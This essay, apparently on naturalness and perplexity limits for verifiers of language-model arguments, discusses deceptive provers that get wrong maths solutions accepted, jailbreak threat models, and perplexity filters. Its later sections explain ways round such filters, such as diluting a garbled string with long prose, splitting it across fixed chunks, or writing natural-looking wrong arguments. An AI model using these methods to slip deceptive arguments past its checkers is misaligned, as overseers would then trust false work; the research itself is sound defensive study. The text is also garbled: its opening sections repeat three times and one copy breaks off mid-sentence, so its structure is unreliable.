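# Naturalness and perplexity limits on the arguments a verifier must withstand

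## Why would anyone limit which arguments a verifier has to withstand?

Language models write long arguments for their answers, such as worked solutions, proofs and audits of schedules, and someone has to decide whether to accept them. Researchers who study this decision borrow terms from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true. The *prover* is the person or model that writes the argument, and the *verifier* is the person or model that reads it and accepts or rejects it. A *deceptive prover* (some papers write "sneaky") tries to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. A *naturalness limit* is a rule that counts a text as a threat to the verifier only if it looks like ordinary or honest writing.

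A good verifier is *complete*, meaning it accepts correct arguments from an honest prover, and *sound*, meaning it rejects wrong arguments, whoever wrote them. Either property is trivial alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. In practice people settle for limits on the error rates. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) certifies a review that accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ.

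In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at OpenAI to write wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. One of these solutions shows how a verifier can be unsound. In the problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, but it divides this by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each person owes $100 instead of $75. Every step after the division follows correctly from the wrong quotient, and the verifier gave the solution a high score.

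### Soundness against every text

Some verifiers can be sound against any text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a prover claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the prover writes. This guarantee comes from the structure of the task and covers each claim separately.

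A learned verifier has no such structure. Its developers fitted a network to examples of right and wrong solutions, and they know only how well it does on average on similar texts. Averages can hide systematic failures, as Zhang and colleagues point out: language models that act as judges agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A prover can exploit any such bias.

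The number of possible texts adds to the difficulty. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 different texts of 200 tokens, roughly the length of a school solution. Most of them are junk, but a verifier that is sound against every text must withstand the junk too. If it wrongly accepted only one in a billion billion of these texts, some 10^922 would still get through, and a deceptive prover needs only one. Random testing will not find them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion tries. Kirchner and colleagues call a perfectly robust verifier unrealistic, for both models and humans.

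So anyone who calls a learned verifier robust must mean something weaker than full soundness, and has to say what. Without a stated threat model, Carlini and colleagues write, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the claim covers all texts, a critic refutes it with one odd string. If its scope stays vague, the defender can answer every counterexample by saying that this sort of text was never meant. A threat model fixes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a verifier the last part comes down to a *threat set*: the collection of texts against which the verifier must be sound. Write v(x, z) = 1 when the verifier accepts solution z to problem x, and 0 when it rejects. Soundness relative to a threat set S is then

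$$\text{for every } x \text{ and every } z \in S:\quad z \text{ wrong} \implies v(x,z)=0.$$

A text outside S that fools the verifier may teach people something useful, but it does not refute the claim.

The choice of S can change a result more than the choice of verifier does. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its output. One attack turned a film reviewer's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which few people would say means the same thing, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. When the researchers kept the attack's search procedure but tightened its rules on meaning and grammar, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, although they had done nothing to make the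 classifiers more robust.

### The precedent from images

Researchers on computer vision had a threat set early, and it was a simple one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it in a way that people could hardly see. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason to cap the change per pixel. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which throws away any difference finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If no pixel differs by more than that, a classifier has no business treating two images differently. The threat set around an image x is then every image x′ with

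$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Such small changes do damage because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the cap on the change to each pixel stays the same.

Carlini and colleagues justify the cap by assuming that small changes do not alter the true class. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. The usual cap for the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs is 8/255, about 3% of the range of pixel values. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended models measured under this cap. The most robust classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. A clear threat set therefore made progress measurable without making the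 problem easy, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still count it as largely unsolved.

The pixel cap also had critics. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. For example, someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. The team set out a range of possible rules, from allowing only changes that no human could detect to having no restriction at all. One rule between these extremes, the "non-suspicious input", lets the attacker submit anything that a human would take for a real input, and a naturalness limit applies this rule to writing.

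Written arguments have no limit as obvious as the pixel cap. Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning, as in their example of replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

For arguments there is a further difficulty, which seems to me the more serious one for anybody hoping to copy the image case.

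## Why would anyone limit which arguments a verifier has to withstand?

Language models write long arguments for their answers, such as worked solutions, proofs and audits of schedules, and somebody has to decide whether to accept them. Researchers studying this decision borrow their terms from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true. The *prover* is the person or model that writes the argument, and the *verifier* is the person or model that reads it and accepts or rejects it. A *deceptive prover* ("sneaky" in some papers) tries to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Under a *naturalness limit*, only texts that look like ordinary or honest writing count as a threat to the verifier.

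A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that it accepts correct arguments from an honest prover, and *sound*, meaning that it rejects wrong arguments, whoever wrote them. Either property is trivial alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. In practice, people allow some rate of error in each. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) certifies a review if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ.

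In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example of unsoundness. They trained a language model at OpenAI to write wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems that a smaller model would accept. In one problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The model's solution adds the areas correctly to 1,150 square feet, but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and arrives at $100 each instead of $75. Every later step follows correctly from the wrong quotient, and the verifier gave the solution a high score.

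### Soundness against every text

Some verifiers can be sound against any text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a prover claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the prover writes. This guarantee comes from the structure of the task and covers each claim separately.

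A learned verifier has no such structure behind it. Its developers fitted a network to examples of right and wrong solutions, and they know only how well it does on average over similar texts. Averages can hide systematic failures. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models acting as judges agree well with human preferences overall, but favour answers because of their position, their length, or because the judge wrote them. A prover can exploit any such bias.

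The number of possible texts adds to the difficulty. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 different texts of 200 tokens, roughly the length of a school solution. Most of them are junk, but a verifier that is sound against every text must withstand the junk too. If it wrongly accepted only one in a billion billion of these texts, it would still accept about 10^922, and a deceptive prover needs only one. Random testing is a poor way to find such failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Kirchner and colleagues call a perfectly robust verifier unrealistic, whether the verifier is a model or a human.

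So anyone who calls a learned verifier robust must mean something weaker than full soundness, and has to say what. Without a stated threat model, Carlini and colleagues write, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the claim covers all texts, a critic refutes it with one odd string. If its scope stays vague, the defender can answer every counterexample by replying that the claim never covered that sort of text. A threat model fixes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a verifier the last part comes down to a *threat set*: the collection of texts against which the verifier must be sound. Write v(x, z) = 1 when the verifier accepts solution z to problem x, and 0 when it rejects. Soundness relative to a threat set S is then

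$$\text{for every } x \text{ and every } z \in S:\quad z \text{ wrong} \implies v(x,z)=0.$$

A text outside S that fools the verifier may teach people something useful, but it does not refute the claim.

The choice of threat set can change a result drastically. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. One attack changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, but few readers would say the two phrases mean the same thing. When the team kept the attack's search procedure and tightened its rules on meaning and grammar, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, even though they had done nothing to make the classifiers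 more robust.

### The precedent from images

Researchers on computer vision had a threat set early, and it was a simple one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it in a way that people could hardly see. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason to cap the change per pixel. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which throws away any difference finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel differs by less than that, a classifier has no business treating two images differently. The threat set around an image x is then every image x′ with

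$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Such small changes do damage because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel is capped at ε.

Later work used larger caps, which Carlini and colleagues justify by assuming that small changes do not alter an image's true class. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. A standard cap for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, is 8/255, about 3% of the range of pixel values. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended models measured under this cap. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. A clear threat set made progress measurable,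 but *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem as largely unsolved.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized the pixel cap in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that real attackers often have no need to keep their changes small. For example, someone trying to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. They described a range of possible rules, from allowing only changes that no human could detect to allowing any input at all. One rule between these extremes, the "non-suspicious input", lets the attacker submit anything that a human would take for a real input. A naturalness limit applies a similar rule to writing.

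Written arguments have no limit as obvious as the pixel cap. Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. A single word can also reverse the meaning, as when they replace "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A more basic problem is that the reason for the pixel cap doesn't hold for arguments. A classifier should ignore a small change to a photograph because the right label stays the same, but a verifier has to notice a small change to an argument because it can make a correct step wrong, as replacing 2.875 with 3.25 did. There also isn't always an original to measure changes from, since a deceptive prover can write its text from scratch.

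People who work on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, have found the same gap. Rando and colleagues see no meaningful bound on jailbreak attackers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, add that attackers gain little by making an attack invisible, because no human checks the prompts, and that only the model's limit on input length restricts them.

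### What Kirchner and colleagues asked of their verifier

Kirchner and colleagues drew their line around provers instead of texts. Let π be the honest prover, π(x) its solution to problem x, and H the family of models to which π belongs. Their definition of soundness is

$$\text{for every } \pi' \in H \text{ and every } x:\quad \pi'(x) \text{ wrong} \implies v(x,\pi'(x))=0.$$

The verifier does not have to withstand arguments from provers outside the class H. The stated aim is to learn whether one system can trust another "of a certain size, architecture, and trained with certain algorithms", and for that the verifier only needs to withstand the class of models that one takes answers from.

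How much this excludes depends on what "family" means. A large network can learn to output almost any string, including gibberish, so size and architecture alone rule out very little, and the training algorithm has to narrow the set. However, in the theorem that connects the training game to soundness, H is the set of all deterministic mappings from problems to solutions, which excludes no text.

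For the experiments they relaxed the definition, since they considered perfect soundness impractical for neural networks. They wanted the verifier to withstand a limited set of attacks that are relatively "close" to the honest prover, so that it would not miss small errors that invalidate a conclusion. The set-up kept the attacks close. In the main training runs, one model played both the honest and the deceptive prover under different instructions, starting from a model that had seen human-written derivations. The training objective also subtracted a small penalty for drifting from that starting model, based on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They took the penalty's weight from ChatGPT's default training settings. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but they did not define "close" numerically, so another team could not tell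 whether the claim covers a given attack.

Later work has kept completeness and soundness as the target. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has a "faithful" and a "sneaky" translator write up answers for the verifier, and gives the sneaky one the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer.

### Perplexity, and the case for a limit

Perplexity is a number that one could attach to "close". A *language model* goes through a text token by token and, before each one, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that did come gives the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks as a text gets longer, so on this measure every long text would look strange. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of N tokens w₁ … w_N it is

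$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\right).$$

Text that a model predicts well has low perplexity. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

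Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* uses a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". Under a model that assigns each colour probability 1/3, the text's perplexity is 3. Under a model that assigns red 80% and blue 10%, it is 1.89. Any limit of this kind must therefore specify a *reference model*, the language model used to compute perplexity. The threat set can then be defined as all texts with perplexity at most a threshold T.

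One reason for a limit is that a deceptive prover produced by training starts as a language model, and language models write probable text. Nonsense strings that fool the verifier surely exist, but they matter little if no prover would ever write them. How far this holds depends on how strongly training pushes the prover towards whatever the verifier accepts. A second reason is that verifiers may be more likely to fail on improbable text. Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points of low probability. If learned verifiers are similar, soundness everywhere would be hardest to achieve on improbable text, which their training examples cover least.

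A shared limit would also make results comparable. Jailbreak attacks range from gibberish suffixes to imitations of human persuasion, and their inventors report success at different combinations of fluency, length and compute. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed counting an attack only if its text is likely enough under a fixed reference model, which would give language a common standard like the pixel cap in vision.

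The best argument, I

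## Why would anyone limit which arguments a verifier has to withstand?

Language models write long arguments for their answers, such as worked solutions, proofs and audits of schedules, and somebody has to decide whether to accept them. Research on this decision borrows its terms from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true. The *prover* is the person or model that writes an argument for an answer, and the *verifier* is the person or model that reads the argument and accepts or rejects it. A *deceptive prover* (some papers write "sneaky") tries to get a wrong answer past the verifier. A *naturalness limit* is a rule that the verifier only has to withstand arguments that look like ordinary or honest writing.

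A good verifier is *complete*, meaning it accepts correct arguments from an honest prover, and *sound*, meaning it rejects wrong arguments, whoever wrote them. It needs both because a verifier could be complete just by accepting everything, or sound just by rejecting everything. In practice, people only require limits on the error rates. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, certify a review if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ.

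Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example of unsoundness in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a language model at OpenAI to write wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems and get a smaller model, the verifier, to accept them. In one problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint costs 50 dollars and covers 400 square feet. The total area is 1,150 square feet, which divided by 400 is 2.875, so they need three gallons, which cost 150 dollars, or 75 each. The model's solution adds the areas correctly but gives the quotient as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and arrives at 100 dollars each. Every later line follows correctly from that error, and the verifier gave the solution a high score.

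### Soundness against every text

Some verifiers can be sound against any text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a prover claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the prover writes. The guarantee comes from the structure of the task and covers each claim separately.

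A learned verifier has no such structure. Its developers fitted a network to examples of right and wrong solutions, and they know only how well it does on average over similar texts. Averages can hide systematic failures, and a prover can exploit any of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that language models acting as judges agree well with human preferences overall, yet favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge generated them.

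The number of possible texts makes the problem harder. Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 different texts of 200 tokens, roughly the length of a school solution. Most are junk, but a verifier that is sound against every text must withstand the junk too. If it wrongly accepted only one in a billion billion texts, some 10^922 would still get through, and a deceptive prover needs only one. Random testing is unlikely to find such failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Kirchner and colleagues call perfect robustness unrealistic for both model and human verifiers.

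So anyone who calls a learned verifier robust must mean something weaker than full soundness, and has to say what. Without a stated threat model, Carlini and colleagues write, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the claim covers all texts, a critic refutes it with one odd string. If its scope stays vague, the defender can answer every counterexample by replying that the claim never covered that sort of text. A threat model fixes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a verifier the last part comes down to a *threat set*: the collection of texts against which the verifier must be sound. Write v(x, z) = 1 when the verifier accepts solution z to problem x, and 0 when it rejects. Soundness relative to a threat set S is then

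$$\text{for every } x \text{ and every } z \in S:\quad z \text{ wrong} \implies v(x,z)=0.$$

A text outside S that fools the verifier may teach people something useful, but it does not refute the claim.

The choice of threat set can change a result drastically. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. One attack turned a film reviewer's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which switched the classifier's answer from positive to negative but also changed the review's meaning. When the team kept the attack's search procedure but tightened its rules on meaning and grammar, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, even though they had done nothing to make the classifiers more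 robust.

### The precedent from images

Researchers on computer vision had a threat set early, and it was a simple one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by changing it in a way that people could hardly see. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason to cap the change per pixel. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which throws away any difference finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel differs by less than that, a classifier has no business treating two images differently. The threat set around an image x is then every image x′ with

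$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Such small changes do damage because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the cap on the change to each pixel is fixed.

Researchers later used larger caps, which Carlini and colleagues justify by assuming that small changes do not alter an image's true class. A cat with slightly altered pixels is still a cat, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. A standard cap for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, is 8/255, about 3% of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended models, all measured under this cap. The most robust of them correctly classifies 93.6% of untouched images and 75.28% of attacked ones. A clear threat set let researchers measure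 progress but did not make the problem easy, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still counts it as largely unsolved.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also criticized the pixel cap in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that real attackers often do not need to keep their changes small. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a copyright detector, because the viewers do not mind. The paper describes a range of possible rules, from allowing only changes that no human could detect to having no restriction at all. One rule between these extremes, "non-suspicious input", lets the attacker submit anything that a human would take for a real input. A naturalness limit applies a similar rule to writing.

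Written arguments have no limit as obvious as the pixel cap. Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Changing a single word can reverse the meaning, as in their example of replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A more basic problem is that the reason for the pixel cap doesn't apply to arguments. A classifier should ignore a small change to a photograph because the correct label stays the same, but a verifier has to detect a small change to an argument because it can make a correct step wrong, as replacing 2.875 with 3.25 did. There also isn't always an original to measure changes against, since a deceptive prover can write its text from scratch.

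Researchers studying *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, have found the same gap. Rando and colleagues see no meaningful bound on the attacker there. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, add that no human checks the prompts, so attackers gain little by making an attack invisible, and they are limited only by how much text the model can take in.

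### What Kirchner and colleagues asked of their verifier

Kirchner and colleagues drew their line around provers instead of texts. Let π be the honest prover, π(x) its solution to problem x, and H the family of models to which π belongs. Their definition of soundness is

$$\text{for every } \pi' \in H \text{ and every } x:\quad \pi'(x) \text{ wrong} \implies v(x,\pi'(x))=0.$$

The verifier only has to withstand arguments from provers in the class H. The team wanted to know whether one system can trust another "of a certain size, architecture, and trained with certain algorithms", and for that purpose H only needs to cover the kind of models from which one takes answers.

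How much this excludes depends on what "family" means. A large network can learn to output almost any chosen string, including gibberish, so size and architecture alone rule out very little. Any further restriction has to come from the training algorithm. In the theorem that connects their training game to soundness, H is the set of all deterministic mappings from problems to solutions, so it excludes no text.

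The team relaxed the definition for the experiments because they considered perfect soundness impractical for neural networks. They aimed for robustness to a limited set of attacks relatively "close" to the honest prover, so that the verifier would not miss small errors that invalidate a conclusion. The training set-up kept the attacks close. In the main runs, one model played both the honest and the deceptive prover under different instructions, starting from a model that had seen human-written derivations. The training objective also included a small penalty for drifting from that starting model, measured by *KL divergence*, which is how far one probability distribution is from another. The team took the weight of the penalty from ChatGPT's default training settings. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but "close" had no numerical threshold, so another team could not tell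 whether the claim covers a given attack.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps this framing and again aims for completeness and soundness. It has a "faithful" and a "sneaky" translator write up answers for the verifier, and it gives the sneaky translator the correct answer so that the translator can avoid it.

### Perplexity, and the case for a limit

Perplexity is one number that could stand behind a word like "close". A *language model* goes through a text token by token and, before each one, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that did come gives the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks as a text gets longer, so on this measure every long text would look strange. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of N tokens it is

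$$\mathrm{PPL} = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\right).$$

The more predictable a text is to a model, the lower its perplexity. If the model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the text was as hard to predict as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

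Perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* uses a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". Under a model that gives each colour probability 1/3, the text's perplexity is 3. Under a model that gives red probability 0.8 and blue 0.1, it is 1.89. Anyone who sets a perplexity limit therefore has to name a *reference model*, the language model used to compute perplexity. The threat set can then be all texts whose perplexity under that model is at most some threshold T.

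One good reason for such a limit is that a deceptive prover that comes out of training began as a language model, and language models mostly write probable text. Nonsense strings that fool the verifier may well exist, but they do little harm if no prover would ever write them. How far this holds depends on how hard the training pushes the prover towards whatever the verifier accepts. There is also some reason to expect verifiers to fail on improbable text. Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points of low probability. If learned verifiers are similar, soundness against every possible argument would be hardest to achieve on improbable text, where their training examples taught them least.

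A shared limit would also make results comparable, as the pixel cap did for vision. Jailbreak attacks range from gibberish suffixes to imitations of human persuasion, and their inventors report success with different combinations of fluency, length and computation. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues therefore proposed a common rule in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025): an attack counts only if its text is likely enough under a fixed reference model.

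Anyone with the reference model can also enforce a perplexity limit, by computing an argument's perplexity and refusing it above T without reading further. The operator of an image classifier can't enforce the pixel cap, because they cannot check that a photograph lies within 8/255 of an original they have never seen. The perplexity filter rejects all text above the threshold, so the verifier and filter together are sound against such text by construction. This looked promising against jailbreaks at first because, as Jain and colleagues noted, unconstrained attacks are typically gibberish with high perplexity. But the filter also refuses honest arguments whose strange wording puts them above T.

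With such a filter in place, the verifier only has to withstand the wrong arguments that remain below the threshold. The paint solution is plain schoolroom prose with one wrong quotient, and a reader would not call it unnatural. This leaves open whether naturalness limits keep out real deception or only gibberish.

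## How can "looks like honest text" be measured?

The simplest naturalness limit caps the perplexity of the whole argument. Perplexity is e raised to the average *surprisal* of the argument's tokens. If the reference model gave a token probability p, the token's surprisal is −ln p, measured in nats (natural-log units). A token with probability 1/20 has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and one with probability 1/8,100 has about 9.

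Suppose that an argument has 200 tokens. Of these, 180 are ordinary prose at 3 nats each, and the other 20 form a garbled string at 9 nats each. The average is

$$\frac{180 \times 3 + 20 \times 9}{200} = 3.6 \text{ nats},$$

which gives a perplexity of about 37. The ordinary prose alone would score about 20 and the garbled string alone about 8,100. A cap of 50 therefore admits the argument with its garbled string. The prover can also dilute the string further by writing more. With 1,180 ordinary tokens around it instead of 180, the average falls to 3.1 nats and the perplexity to 22. A whole-text cap thus leaves the most room for odd stretches in long arguments, and the prover usually decides how long an argument is.

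*Windowed perplexity* deals with this by scoring short stretches separately. Jain and colleagues cut each prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and rejected the prompt if any chunk scored too high. In the example, at least one chunk lies entirely inside the garbled string and scores 8,100, however much prose surrounds it. Fixed chunks can still miss shorter strings. If a garbled string of 10 tokens falls half in one chunk and half in the next, each chunk averages 6 nats and scores only about 400. A window that slides one token at a time avoids this. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that act as judges, uses a sliding window of 10 tokens.

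The filter also needs a threshold, which depends on which texts must pass. Jain and colleagues set it to the highest score of any window in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filter would flag none of them. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* instead allows the filter to flag up to 5% of a model's unmodified replies.

A windowed score is still an average, only over fewer tokens, so a single wrong number may not stand out even if the reference model assigns it a very low probability. For example, one token at 9 nats among nine at 3 nats gives an average of 3.6 nats, the same as the diluted text. Shorter windows would be more sensitive to single tokens, but they would also react to every rare name. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high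 perplexity. This makes perplexity harder to use here, because many arguments consist largely of mathematics or code.

Neither version measures meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three sentences and their perplexities under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. The typing error raises perplexity far more than the reversal of meaning does. The paper therefore warns against using perplexity to judge whether a change to a text is imperceptible. This is less of a fault for a naturalness limit, since "This film is bad" is natural English, but it becomes a problem when someone takes low perplexity as a sign that an argument is close to the honest one.

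### Counting word pairs

The reference model need not be a neural network. Boreiko and colleagues built theirs by counting how often each token follows each other token in a large body of text. With C for the number of occurrences and V for the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}w_n) + 1}{C(w_{n-1}) + V}.$$

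Adding 1 to every count keeps pairs that never occurred from having probability zero. A window of 8 tokens contains 7 pairs, so its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_2(w_1 \dots w_8) = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

The counts come from a trillion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of text, including its web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, question-and-answer sites and computer code. The team set the threshold at 38,276, and 99.9% of windows from held-out natural text score below it. An attack counts only if every 8-token window in it also scores below the threshold.

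This threshold is lenient. The team split text into tokens with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 model, which has 32,000 entries, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a perplexity of 32,000. The threshold allows an average of 10.55 nats per pair, or about 74 nats per window. If a common token occurs a billion times in the training text, a pair that starts with it but never occurs there has a probability of about one in a billion, or 20.7 nats. A window can contain three such pairs and still pass if its other four pairs are common.

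Boreiko and colleagues preferred counts to a neural model for several reasons. A fixed table of counts does not depend on which chat model is under attack, so results for different models are comparable. Anyone can look up which word pairs raised a score and which part of the training text they come from. A neural reference model can be vulnerable to adversarial text, and it takes much more computation to run. The team also worried that a neural filter could seem stronger than it is merely because searching for text that passes it takes more computation. On ordinary instructions, word-pair perplexity correlates well with perplexity under a Llama 2 model.

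The measure uses only pairs of tokens. The team also tried sequences of up to six tokens, but these separated natural text from machine-made attack strings less well. The longer a sequence is, the more often it is missing from the training text even when it is good English, so the threshold has to rise to let it through.

A word-pair model scores each word using only the one before it, so it cannot detect nonsense built from familiar pairs. In the phrase "a gallon of paint the town hall of fame", every neighbouring pair is familiar ("of paint", "paint the", "town hall", "hall of"), but the whole means nothing. A neural model that processes the entire phrase might detect this.

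The counts also define "natural" relative to a particular collection of text. When the team translated 300 English requests into other languages, the filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions, 29.0% of the German and none of the Chinese, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. The content was the same, so these differences come only from the counts and from how the vocabulary splits each language into tokens. Long arguments are also harder to pass through the filter, because the team checked the threshold on prompts that average 30 tokens, while a worked solution is usually several times longer and has that many more windows that could fail.

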